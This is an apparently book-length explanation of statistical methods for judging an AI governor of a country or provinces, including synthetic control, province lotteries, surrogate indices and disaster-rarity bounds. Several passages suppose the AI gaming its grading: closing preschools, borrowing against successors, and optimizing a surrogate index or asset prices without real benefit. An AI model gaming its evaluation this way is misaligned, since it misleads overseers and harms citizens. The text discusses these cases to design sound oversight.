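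The estimate is reliable only if the AI treats the test briefings as it would treat real ones, the model version tested is the one that governs, and the economy responds to interest rates as it did before. That last assumption is less likely to hold if people behave differently because an AI is in charge. The method also cannot be used to grade a policy that no earlier government tried, because there is no record of its effects.

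An AI would also make policy shocks easier to identify. If ministers sometimes override it for reasons unrelated to the economy, logs would show exactly how far policy departed from the AI's choice. A country could also add small random changes to the interest rate to learn their effects, but the estimates might be too imprecise to be useful. If these changes had a standard deviation of 0.25 points and inflation had 1 point of noise each quarter, then after ten years the estimated effect of a 1-point rate rise on inflation would still have a standard error of about 0.6 points, which may be as large as the effect itself. Larger random changes would make the estimate more precise but would make policy worse during the test.

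## What would have happened under a different government?

The distance to minimum loss does not measure whether an AI governor raised average growth. Estimating that effect requires a *control group* of comparable places that the AI does not govern. For the invented country, these are the similar countries that grew by 3 percent a year while it grew by 5. But it might have grown faster than they did under any government.

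### Difference-in-differences

The simplest correction uses the years before the AI took office. Suppose the country grew by 3.5 percent a year in the previous six years and similar countries grew by 2.5. It was already 1 point ahead, so only 1 point of its later 2-point lead is new. This calculation is *difference-in-differences*, the change in one place minus the change in the others over the same period:

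(5 − 3.5) − (3 − 2.5) = 1.

The method removes the effects of lasting advantages, such as a good harbour, and of events that affect every country equally, such as a world recession. It assumes *parallel trends*, which *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines as the average gap between the two groups staying constant without the treatment. If the country's lead was already growing, the estimate of the AI's effect includes growth in the lead that would have happened anyway.

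The same paper proposes extending the earlier trend in the gap. Suppose the country's lead was 0.5 points in one six-year period and 1 point in the next. A straight line predicts a lead of 1.5 points without the AI, which leaves only half a point to attribute to the AI. Earlier data cannot prove that the trend would have continued. Each correction also increases the standard error, from 1.2 points for the plain six-year lead to 1.7 for difference-in-differences and 3.0 for the version that extends the trend.

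Evaluators can check the method with a placebo test, in which they pretend that the AI took office six years earlier. If they find an "effect" before the AI was in power, the parallel trends assumption probably does not hold.

### Synthetic control

The parallel trends assumption is hard to believe when places react differently to the same shocks, such as a change in the oil price. But if the invented country exports some oil, a mix of one-third oil exporter and two-thirds manufacturing country might react the same way. If the oil exporter grows by 6 percent and the manufacturing country by 3, the mix grows by 4, and the AI's estimated effect is again 1 percentage point.

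A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of other places, chosen to match the governed place before the change of governor. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, describes the procedure:

1. List the possible comparison places, leaving out any that made a similar change or suffered a large shock of their own.
2. Choose what the mix should reproduce, such as past income, investment and schooling.
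3. Find the weights that bring the mix closest to the governed place before the change. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to 1.
4. Keep those weights afterwards. The estimated effect in each year is the actual outcome minus the outcome of the mix.

Abadie's main example estimates the effect of German reunification in 1990 by comparing West Germany with a weighted mix of five other countries (42 percent Austria, 22 percent United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent Netherlands). In the 1980s, output per head averaged $15,809 in West Germany and $15,802 in the mix, compared with $13,669 in a simple average of all 16 comparison countries. After reunification, West Germany's output per head fell behind the mix's.

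The method assumes that the mix would have kept tracking the country if the government had not changed. A close match over many years makes this more credible, because the mix has followed the country through many shocks. With only a few years of data and many possible comparison countries, some mix will fit by luck. Abadie advises against using the method when the match is poor.

To judge whether the result could be due to chance, evaluators treat each comparison country as if it had changed governors and build a mix for it too. They then divide each country's typical gap from its mix after the change by its typical gap before. The p-value is the share of all these countries, including the one that actually changed governors, whose ratio is at least as large as that country's. With 16 comparison countries, the lowest possible p-value is 1/17, or about 5.9 percent, so even the most extreme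 result would fail the conventional 5 percent test. A single AI-governed country would need at least 19 comparison countries to be able to pass.

Many estimates fail such checks. *Protectionism and economic growth* (2020) studied Sweden after a change of government in 1887 led to higher tariffs. Until then, Sweden and its mix had grown by 1.07 and 1.06 percent a year. Over the next three years Sweden grew by 2.47 percent and the mix by 2.01, but this gap was not large compared with the placebo gaps. *Uncertainty Quantification in Synthetic Controls with Staggered Treatment Adoption* (2022) examined countries that opened their economies at different dates. Once it allowed for uncertainty, the data did not show whether the reforms had raised or lowered income per head.

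Even the German example is disputed. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, argues that the original study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which may exaggerate the cost of reunification. He also repeated the analysis with inflation-adjusted output, using each year from 1960 to 2003 in turn as the reference year for prices. Only 8 of the 44 versions gave a p-value below 0.10.

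Evaluators can prevent some of these disputes by choosing the comparison countries, the data series and the weights before the AI takes office. Abadie points out that calculating the weights requires no data from after the change, so researchers can publish them in advance. Researchers should use only data from before the country announced the change, because investors may react to the announcement.

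### The economic cost of populist leaders

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, used synthetic control to evaluate populist leaders as a group. They searched 770 books, chapters and articles for descriptions of 1,482 leaders who governed 60 countries between 1900 and 2020. They classed a leader as populist if the leader's campaign and time in office centered on a supposed struggle between the people and the elites, regardless of economic policy. Fifty-one leaders qualified, including Juan Perón and Silvio Berlusconi.

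The main analysis covers 28 periods of populist government that began between 1946 and 2004. For each one, Funke and colleagues built a mix of countries without populist leaders that matched the country's output over the previous 15 years. Fifteen years after the populists took office, output per head was on average about 10 percent lower than in the mixes, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. The gap became visible only after two or three years.

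As a placebo test, they assigned the populists to countries that had not had them, more than 1,500 times. The real average gap was three to four times as large as the placebo gap. They also pretended that each populist had taken office five years early, and found that output did not fall behind until the real date.

The evidence about individual leaders is weaker. In most cases the leader's result was in the worst third of the placebo results, but significance at the 5 percent level would require the worst twentieth. A different test, which compares the gaps before and after the change, rejected chance as the explanation at the 10 percent level in most cases. Still, the study's precision comes mainly from averaging many governments, and a first AI governor would have only its own record.

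Populists often take office after a crisis, which could explain some of the loss. Funke and colleagues estimate that a banking crisis raises the probability of a populist taking power by more than 40 percentage points. But the populist-led countries and their mixes had similar histories of banking crises. About 38 percent of both had one in the previous five years, compared with 20 percent of all the comparison countries. The mixes still can't be matched on factors nobody measured, such as public distrust, which might both help populists win and discourage investment.

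The populists' terms lasted 5.5 years on average, so part of the loss in the 15-year figure arose under their successors. The figure measures what follows when a populist takes power, including the effects of any lasting damage to courts and other institutions.

Scholars may also be quicker to call leaders populist after their economies fail. The study's definition of populism ignores economic results, and the loss is similar using other researchers' lists of populists. But those researchers also knew how the economies had done. This problem wouldn't arise with an AI governor, because nobody would need hindsight to know which places it governed.

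In *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the study's simpler regressions, but not its synthetic controls. Adding the years 1915 to 1945 reduced the estimated loss in annual growth from 0.97 to 0.43 percentage points over the first five years, and from 0.73 to 0.53 over 15 years. Neither smaller estimate was statistically significant. The loss therefore seems clearer for the post-war period than for the whole century.

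### Crises and early adopters

The kind of selection that makes populists' records look worse could make an AI governor's look better. Suppose a country normally grows as fast as its neighbours, but a banking crisis puts it 6 points behind them in one year, and it then appoints an AI. If the economy regains the lost ground over the next six years, it will outgrow its neighbours by about 1 point a year under any competent government.

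Difference-in-differences makes this error worse. The crisis lowered the country's average growth by 1 point relative to its neighbours over the six years before the AI took office. The recovery then put it 1 point ahead, so the method attributes 2 points of annual growth to the AI even if the AI contributed nothing. A better comparison would be with countries that had a similar crisis and kept human governments.

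Well-run places may also adopt AI early, because they have good data and officials who can carry out its decisions. Difference-in-differences removes an advantage that stays constant, but not one that is growing. Synthetic control may fail as well, because no weighted average of slower-growing countries can match a country that was growing faster than all of them.

### The 40-province experiment

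A country could remove this selection bias by choosing at random which provinces the AI governs, so that neither a recent crisis nor good administration affects the choice. It could in principle assign human governors at random too, but each person can run only one province at a time. Copies of one AI could run 20 provinces at once, and averaging their results would largely cancel out the luck specific to each province.

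Suppose the AI governs 20 of 40 provinces, and its true effect is 1.5 points of growth a year. Yearly noise in each province has a standard deviation of 5 points, so its variance is 25. A fifth of this variance comes from national shocks that affect all the provinces equally, and these cancel when evaluators subtract one group's average from the other's. The remaining variance of 20 is separate in each province. It falls to 1 in an average of 20 provinces, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2. The years formula then gives

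7.84 × 2 / 1.5² ≈ 7 years.

For a single country with the same noise, the wait was 87 years. After six years, the 40-province experiment would detect the AI's effect 74 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a single country.

Provinces also have lasting differences, and the lottery may happen to give the AI the faster-growing ones. If long-run growth rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, this adds 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1 to the variance however long the experiment lasts. The number of years, *n*, must now satisfy

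7.84 × (2/*n* + 0.1) = 1.5²,

which gives about 11 years.

Subtracting each province's earlier growth would remove the lasting differences but add noise from the earlier years. With 20 years of earlier data, the gain and the loss cancel, and the wait is still 11 years. Shrinkage, which here means subtracting only half of each province's earlier lead or lag, cuts the wait to a little over 8 years.

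The number of provinces matters even more.

| Provinces in each group | Wait with no lasting differences | Wait with lasting differences of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 years | Never |
| 10 | 14 years | 46 years |
| 20 | 7 years | 11 years |
| 50 | 3 years | 3 years |

With six provinces in each group, chance differences between the groups are large enough that no record could reach 80 percent power. Evaluators would need to use earlier data, or pair similar provinces and draw lots within each pair.

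These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Every province keeps the governor that the lottery gave it.
- The AI adds 1.5 points in every province, starting in its first year.
- National shocks affect all the provinces equally, and the rest of the noise is independent between provinces and between years.
- Evaluators know the size of the noise in advance and test once, with a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power.
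- What happens in one province does not affect the others.

Using copies of the same AI makes it less plausible that the provinces' results are independent, because the model may misread the same situation in all 20 at once. If such errors make growth in all the provinces rise and fall together by 1 point from year to year, the wait rises from 7 years to about 10. Adding more AI-governed provinces would not average these errors out.

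The lottery also gives evaluators a better placebo test. They can redraw the lots on paper many times and see how often a random group of 20 provinces leads the others by as much as the AI's group does. There are about 138 billion possible groups, so the test avoids the problem that arises with 16 comparison countries. The redrawing also follows the same procedure the government used to choose the AI's provinces.

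### Introducing the AI in stages

A country that plans to use the AI everywhere can still draw lots for the order in which provinces receive it. The provinces still waiting then serve as the control group. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that different starting dates also let researchers partly test some versions of parallel trends, which they cannot do when every place starts at once.

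But *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of an AI coding tool, warns that the usual regression may be biased when starting dates differ and effects change over time. Suppose the AI adds 1 point to growth in province A at first and 2 points later, as it learns about the province. Province B adopts the AI at that later date and gains 1 point. Growth has risen by 1 point in both provinces since A's early years under the AI, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the AI did nothing for B. Evaluators can avoid this error by comparing B only with provinces that the AI does not yet govern.

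Once the last province adopts the AI, no control group remains. If the rollout takes five years, evaluators therefore cannot use direct comparison to measure how the AI performs over 20 years.

### Moving one governor between places

China has long moved local leaders from city to city, which shows how much evaluators can learn from observing one governor in several places. Yao and Zhang (2014), in *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth*, studied 2,138 party secretaries and mayors in 312 cities between 1994 and 2010, of whom 321 served in more than one city.

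One study modeled a city's growth as the sum of a leader effect, a city effect, a year effect, some measured influences such as population, and noise. If a leader serves in only one city, nobody can separate the leader's effect from the city's. But suppose Li governs city A and then city B, and growth under Li is 2 points higher in B after adjusting for the year. If Li is equally able in both, B has a 2-point advantage. Evaluators can then adjust for that advantage when comparing leaders who governed only A with those who governed only B. In the study, such moves linked 1,196 leaders in 175 cities into one group whose effects could be compared.

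Yao and Zhang rejected the hypothesis that all the leaders in this group were equally good for growth. Differences between leaders accounted for 26 percent of the variation in growth, compared with 8 percent for cities and 12 percent for years. But each leader had only about 4.5 yearly observations, so the leaders' averages would account for about 22 percent of the variation even if growth were random.

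Leaders who moved between cities provide better evidence. When a leader's earlier city grew 1 point faster than expected, the next city grew about 0.36 points faster than expected. The next city's growth before the leader arrived did not significantly predict its growth afterwards. Some of a leader's performance therefore seems to carry over from one city to the next. But the Communist Party chose who moved and where, so it may have sent promising officials to cities that were about to grow anyway.

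Other tests gave mixed results. Yao and Zhang found no sign that a city's growth changed more than chance would explain when its leader changed. But when they shuffled leaders' years at random, leader effects were stronger in the real data than in almost all the shuffled versions. Berry and Fowler object that this test shuffled single years instead of whole terms, so it could mistake runs of good or bad years for leader effects.

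A country could improve on this precedent by rotating two AI models and a human team through the same provinces in random order, so that each province served as its own comparison. Each term would have to be long, because a new governor inherits the results of its predecessor's decisions.

### Spillovers and scale

Even a perfect lottery does not remove the error that arises when an AI draws factories away from neighbouring provinces. If the AI did nothing else, the experiment could still show an effect of 1.5 points, but the benefit would disappear once the AI governed all 40 provinces. The experiment can also understate the AI's effect, for instance if control provinces copy its best policies.

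Leaving out neighbouring places reduces the problem, but Abadie notes that neighbours are often the best comparisons because they share the same regional shocks. Evaluators can instead keep them and work out the direction of the error. If reunification drew investment away from Austria, for example, the synthetic control understates reunification's cost to West Germany. An experiment could measure spillovers more directly by giving the AI a quarter of the provinces in some regions and three-quarters in others. If control provinces do worse where more of their neighbours have the AI, the AI is probably taking growth from the control provinces.

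Success in the provinces may also not carry over to national government. A province has no currency, army or foreign policy, so governing it well is weak evidence of how the AI would handle a currency crisis or a threat of war. Yao and Zhang suggest that city government may be more routine than national government and rely more on the bureaucracy. A national AI could therefore do much more good or harm than its provincial record suggests.

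### Growth from AI in the wider economy

Businesses are adopting AI, which could raise growth no matter who governs. If a country appoints an AI governor while this is happening, comparing growth before and after the appointment would then overstate the governor's effect. A control group of countries without an AI governor removes this error only if business adoption raises growth there by the same amount. If it adds 2 percentage points to growth in an AI-governed country with many software companies but 1 point in the control group, the governor will appear to have added a point that came from businesses.

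A lottery makes it likely that both groups of provinces are similarly exposed to the boom. However, human officials in the control group may still consult the same models, in which case the experiment would compare government by AI with government by people who have AI advice. That is probably the choice the country faces, but a small difference between the two would not show that AI is of little use in government.

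### Consent

Unlike a drug trial, testing an AI governor on a province gives residents no way to refuse except by moving away. Experimenting on whole populations is therefore hard to justify, especially if the AI could do damage that a later government could not repair. But introducing the AI everywhere at once also exposes people to an untested governor, and it leaves no control group for detecting any harm.

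Provinces could instead vote on whether to enter the lottery, with a right to leave and a rule for stopping early if the AI's provinces fall too far behind. Drawing lots only among willing provinces keeps the comparison fair, although the result might not apply to provinces that refused. Even without every resident's consent, a vote gives the experiment the same kind of authority as other policies that a minority opposes.

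### A single governor for the world

If one AI governed every country, evaluators would have no control group. They could still compare the world before and after the AI took over. Abadie considers such comparisons useful for large, immediate effects, but other shocks make them unreliable over longer periods. If world growth rose from 3 to 5 percent over ten years, nobody could tell from that comparison how much came from the AI's policies and how much from new technology.

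A control group would require leaving some countries outside the AI's authority, ideally chosen at random from those willing to stay out. The AI's decisions on trade, climate and war would still affect them, so the comparison would mainly measure how well it handles the internal affairs of the countries it governs.

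## How should results that arrive years later be counted?

Many decisions take longer than a term of office to have their main effect, so even a fair comparison with a control group after six years can miss much of what an AI governor's decisions will eventually change.

### How long policies take

Interest rates affect prices fairly quickly. In *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, Havránek and Rusnák (2012) collected 198 estimates, from 67 studies, of how prices respond when a central bank raises its rate. After correcting for weaknesses in some of the studies, they found that the effect on prices peaks after 29 months on average. The delay averages about 42 months in the United States but only 11 to 19 months in five newer EU members. Havránek and Rusnák link longer delays to developed financial systems, where banks have more ways to protect themselves from surprises. In about half of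 the estimates, prices were still falling when the study period ended, so the true peak may come later.

In *Highway Grants* (2012), Leduc and Wilson studied unexpected changes in federal highway funding for US states. After an increase, a state's output rises for a year or two, probably because of the extra spending. That effect fades, and output rises sharply after six to eight years, when the new roads are in use. An evaluator looking in year four could conclude that the money had achieved nothing lasting. Construction can also run very late. The European Court of Auditors, in *EU transport infrastructure* (2026), found that the EU's transport megaprojects are on average 17 years behind their original plans. According to Railway Gazette, that average covers the five projects with available data.

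The results of education policy take even longer to appear. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, followed more than 4,000 children who applied to public preschools between 1997 and 2003 and whose admission depended on a random tie-break. Attending preschool raised the share who went to college on time by 8 percentage points, from 46 percent. It took 14 years for children who applied at age four in 1997 to reach college age.

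Cuts in emissions can take decades to show up in temperatures. Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, simulated cuts that began in 2020. If all human emissions of carbon dioxide had stopped at once, most simulations would have shown a statistically clear effect on global temperature by 2033. With cuts of 5 percent a year, this would have taken until 2044, because natural variation hides the effect. Samset, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability*, found that removing the influence of sea-surface temperatures could reveal the effect up to nine years sooner, much as subtracting the effect of oil prices from economic growth helps isolate the effect of a policy.

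### Inherited and unfinished results

Suppose an AI governs from the start of 2031 to the end of 2036. With the delays above, the timeline could look like this:

| Decision | Who made it | Main result | Who is in office by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028: more money for highways | Predecessor | 2034–2036: output rises | The AI |
| January 2030: higher interest rates | Predecessor | Mid-2032: largest effect on prices | The AI |
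| 2031: global carbon dioxide cuts of 5 percent a year | The AI and other governments | 2055: clear effect on temperature | A successor |
| 2033: more money for highways | The AI | 2039–2041: output rises | A successor |
| 2033: more preschool places | The AI | 2047: more children enter college | A successor |

Difference-in-differences does not remove the results inherited from a predecessor, because they arrive after the change of governor. Evaluators can reduce the error by listing the projects that are unfinished when the AI takes office and estimating what each will add. If they expect the predecessor's highways to raise growth by 0.4 points a year in the last three years of the AI's six-year term, they should subtract 0.2 points from its average growth over the term.

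A fixed grading date also rewards an AI governor for raising growth with debt that it leaves to its successor. Suppose the AI borrows an extra 1 percent of annual output in its first year, 2 percent in its second, and so on up to 6 percent in its sixth, and spends the money. Suppose also that each extra dollar of spending raises output by one dollar, which is in the middle of the range Leduc and Wilson cite from a survey of such estimates. Growth is then about 1 percentage point a year higher for six years. Ignoring interest and extra tax revenue, debt rises by 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 percent of annual output. The successor must either keep borrowing an extra 6 percent of output every year or stop and accept a recession.

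Preschool has the opposite problem. A full-day place in Boston costs about $13,000 a year, and the gain in college entry comes long after the grading date, so an AI that wanted a good grade in 2036 would do better to close the preschools.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers often can't wait for final results either. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. Tumour size is then a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used to predict a result that arrives much later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They need older data with both early and late outcomes, and a new experiment with only early ones. The method has three steps:

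1. In the older data, find a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early outcomes and people's background characteristics.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the new experiment. Each person's predicted late outcome is their *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated late effect.

Suppose an AI reforms the schools in 20 provinces chosen by lottery. In older records, each extra percentage point of attendance predicts 0.4 points more college entry, and each extra point on a maths test predicts 0.5 points more. After two years, the reform has raised attendance by 3 points and maths scores by 4. The estimated effect on college entry is

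0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside in the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The gain averaged 11.7 points in the first six quarters, so anyone who assumed it would last would have overstated the nine-year effect by more than 80 percent. The surrogate index put the nine-year effect at 6.1 points, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt from the same six quarters and a formula estimated from 13,725 people in three other places.

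The estimate depends on how much early data goes into the index. It is only 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three. Nobody could have known from the first 18 months of the Riverside experiment that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have correctly predicted late results in past studies.

### When early measures mislead

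The method rests on three assumptions. First, the treated and control groups must be similar, which a lottery ensures on average. Second, the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old and new data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. Third, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early ones, an assumption called *surrogacy*. Once evaluators know a person's early outcomes, knowing whether that person was treated must not help predict the late one.

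Athey and colleagues used the Riverside data to check the last two assumptions. With six quarters of early outcomes, they found no clear violation of surrogacy, but comparability failed. The estimate was still close to the truth, though researchers can't rely on that elsewhere. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points.

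Boston's preschools show how surrogacy can fail. Gray-Lobe and colleagues found that preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores in any grade from 3 to 10, but raised college entry by 8 percentage points. An index built only from those test scores would have predicted almost no effect on college entry. Preschool also reduced suspensions and juvenile incarceration, so an index that included behaviour might have captured some of the benefit.

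The method also has a mixed record across studies. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine randomized trials in poorer countries with results 5 to 20 years after treatment. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which they attribute to missing early measures and errors in the prediction formula. But its standard errors were about half those from the actual late outcomes, because the index leaves out much of the noise in those outcomes.

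Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound, but it can also overestimate the effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that people in the older data may have received further investments after the early measurements. If pupils with good early scores later got into better schools, the formula would attribute the schools' effects to the scores.

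### Would old relationships hold under an AI?

An AI governor with unfamiliar policies could violate both surrogacy and comparability. Suppose the AI in the school example raised maths scores by drilling pupils on the test, without improving their chances of entering college. The true effect would then be 1.2 points instead of 3.2. Human governments can teach to the test too, but an AI that knows the formula could search thousands of policies for those that raise the index most, many of which might do little for the late outcome.

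The economy may also change for reasons unrelated to the governor. If businesses adopt AI and demand for certain jobs collapses, 18 months of employment may no longer predict the next seven years, as it did in California in the 1980s.

Evaluators have several ways to reduce these risks:

- **Use many early measures.** Raising maths scores, attendance, behaviour and teachers' assessments together is hard without really improving education. Evaluators could also keep some of the measures secret from the AI.
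- **Test the formula on the way.** They can predict the fifth-year results from the second-year ones, then check the prediction in year five. A failure would be a warning about the later predictions, although success would not guarantee them.
- **Learn from whole experiments.** *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) predicts an experiment's late results from its average early ones, which requires weaker assumptions than using data on individuals. But this needs many past experiments with known late results, and there are none yet for AI governors.
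- **Keep following the original groups.** *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on experience with digital services, concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

Evaluators may still be able to follow the original groups after the AI has taken over every province. They could use the original lottery to compare children who started school under the AI with those who started under human officials. Since both groups would later live under the AI, the comparison would measure only the effect of coming under it earlier.

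Emissions are an easier case because the link between carbon dioxide and temperature is physical and does not depend on who governs. Evaluators can measure emissions now and use climate models to estimate the later benefit. Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2022) make a related point in the title of their reply to the 2020 emissions study, *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation benefits*.

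### Asset prices and forecasts

Asset prices can react to a policy within days. Someone who buys a 30-year government bond has reason to care about the country's finances in 30 years, and someone who buys land beside a planned railway is paying for the land partly because they expect trains to run there. If a country's bonds fall in price after its AI governor publishes a budget, and similar countries' bonds do not, investors probably expect the budget to raise inflation or make repayment less likely.

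But prices respond mainly to surprises, so an AI that investors already expected to govern well could do so for years without moving prices. Prices also mostly don't reflect benefits that investors cannot own, such as a four-year-old's better chance of going to college. If evaluators promoted the AI whenever asset prices rose, it would have a reason to favour asset owners over everyone else.

Independent forecasters can cover a wider range of outcomes. Evaluators could ask them for one forecast with the AI's policy and one without it, and use the difference as a provisional estimate of its effect. (Scoring the AI's own forecasts is a separate test, of its judgement.)

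Britain's departure from the European Union gives one check on such forecasts. According to *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studies from around the time of the 2016 referendum predicted a loss of about 4 percent of output per head, which closely matched the researchers' estimate for 2021. But *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, by Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, estimates that the loss had grown to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of 2025. By that estimate, the forecasts missed a third to a half of the loss after a decade, possibly because the process took longer than anyone expected.

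### Balance-sheet accounts

Evaluators can discourage borrowing from the future by measuring what the governor leaves behind as well as what it produces. A balance sheet lists what a government owns and owes. The invented balance sheet below continues the borrowing example, with all figures given as percentages of annual output at the time the AI took office.

| | First day | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
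| Roads, buildings and other capital | 100 | 104 |
| Oil and other natural resources | 60 | 48 |
| Debt | −50 | −71 |
| Net worth | 110 | 81 |

Judged by the growth figures, the AI added an extra percentage point a year, but the balance sheet shows that the government became poorer by 29 percent of a year's output. The AI may not be responsible for all of that loss. If the previous government would have extracted the same oil and built the same roads without the extra borrowing, the AI is responsible for 21 of those 29 points.

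The values in such accounts can mislead. Oil reserves lose value when the world price falls, so evaluators should use the prices from the AI's first day for both columns. Accountants often value roads and railways at what they cost to build, which can make waste look like investment. The European Court of Auditors found that cost estimates for the EU's megaprojects had risen by 82 percent. Valued at cost, those projects would seem worth almost twice as much as planned, although they would carry no more trains or ships. Valuing a project by its expected use would be better, but that requires another forecast.

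A government's balance sheet also usually leaves out its citizens' education and health, the quality of its courts, and the climate, so an AI graded on net worth could neglect them.

### Provisional grades

Evaluators could keep the grade open after year six. For each major decision, they would record the predicted effect, a range of uncertainty and the date when they expect the real result. For the school reform, they would record a predicted effect of 3.2 points on college entry, then replace it with the actual figure when the pupils reached college age. Auditors already revise some judgements in this way. The European Court of Auditors' 2026 report updates a 2020 report and adds an average of four years to the projects' delays.

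As with the choice of outcomes, evaluators should fix the revision dates in advance, or the AI's supporters and opponents could each demand a revision whenever the latest figures suited them.

Keeping an AI's grade open to revision discourages it from improving present results by making later ones worse, but only if the revisions still affect the AI. They might not, because a newer model could replace it before the results arrive. A country could instead delay part of the reward, for example by letting the AI run schools on renewable terms and considering permanent authority only after the first pupils have grown up.

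### After 2, 5 and 20 years

After two years, much of what has happened comes from the previous government. In an average country, even the AI's first interest rate decision would not yet have fully affected prices. In an established democracy, the 95 percent range around the AI's lead in growth would be about 3.6 points either way, so only a very large success or failure would stand out. Evaluators could fairly report early measures, changes in the balance sheet and independent forecasts, but they should label any estimate of later effects as a prediction.

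After five years, interest rate decisions from about the first two and a half years would have had their peak effect on prices. In a country like the United States, this would be true only of decisions from the first year and a half. Evaluators could check their early predictions about employment and school attendance against actual results. The range around the growth lead would still be about 2.3 points either way, and the larger gains from new highways would not yet have arrived. The evidence by then could justify giving the AI a wider but reversible role in the functions where the early predictions had proved accurate.

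After 20 years, the range would narrow to about 1.1 points either way, if yearly noise is independent and the comparison countries remain suitable. Children who entered preschool in the AI's first six years would have reached college age, and most of its early roads would be in use, unless they were delayed as long as the EU's megaprojects. Evaluators could judge many of its early decisions by their results. The temperature record might still not show the effect of emissions cuts from its first year, and its most recent school reforms would be as untested as a new governor's.

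## What does a record without disasters prove?

Some disasters, such as major wars, famines and banking collapses, are so rare that a governor could spend 20 years in office without one, whether it did a great deal to prevent them or did nothing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The probability of none in *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that still fits a clean record, by the usual 95 percent standard, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

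(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It takes about 300 years without a disaster to show that the risk is below 1 percent a year. The rule overstates the bound for short records, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk that fits the record |
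|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Six quiet years under the invented AI governor therefore can't rule out a disaster every three years. A clean record also does little to distinguish between lower, more realistic risks. The chance of twenty quiet years is 98 percent if the yearly risk of disaster is 0.1 percent, and 82 percent if it is 1 percent. By Bayes' rule, twenty quiet years shift the odds towards the lower risk by a factor of only 1.2, while a single year with a disaster would shift them towards the higher risk by a factor of 10.

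### The peace since 1945

No war since 1945 has been as deadly as the Second World War, and many scholars give some of the credit to alliances, trade and the spread of democracy. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, asked whether luck could explain this "long peace". His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter. A large war began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

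Clauset then simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changes. Wars start in the same years as the real ones, but each war's size is drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. In 62 percent of these histories, some period at least as long as the one from 1940 to 2003 has as few large wars. If large wars keep arriving at the slower rate, the peace will not stand out from chance by the conventional standard until about 100 years after 2003. With no large wars at all, it would do so only a few decades sooner.

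Other researchers think the data already show a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled all battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars, and found that the pattern most likely changed around 1950, possibly for the better. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) found changes around the two World Wars and again late in the 20th century. The studies disagree about the dates, but using more of the data probably does help. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset puts the wait at 100 to 140 years and says that information on who fought, where and why might shorten it. His own result rules out only a dramatic change in the risk of war.

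The rate of large wars after 1940 was about half the earlier rate. If an AI that governed the whole world also halved it, evaluators who looked only at the number and size of wars might need about 160 years to be sure.

### Driverless cars

A fleet of cars can build up a record faster than a government, because many cars drive at once. Even so, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

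The rule of three gives the lower end of that range. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. It would need about 18 billion miles to show that it was a fifth safer, using the same error rates as the years formula. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

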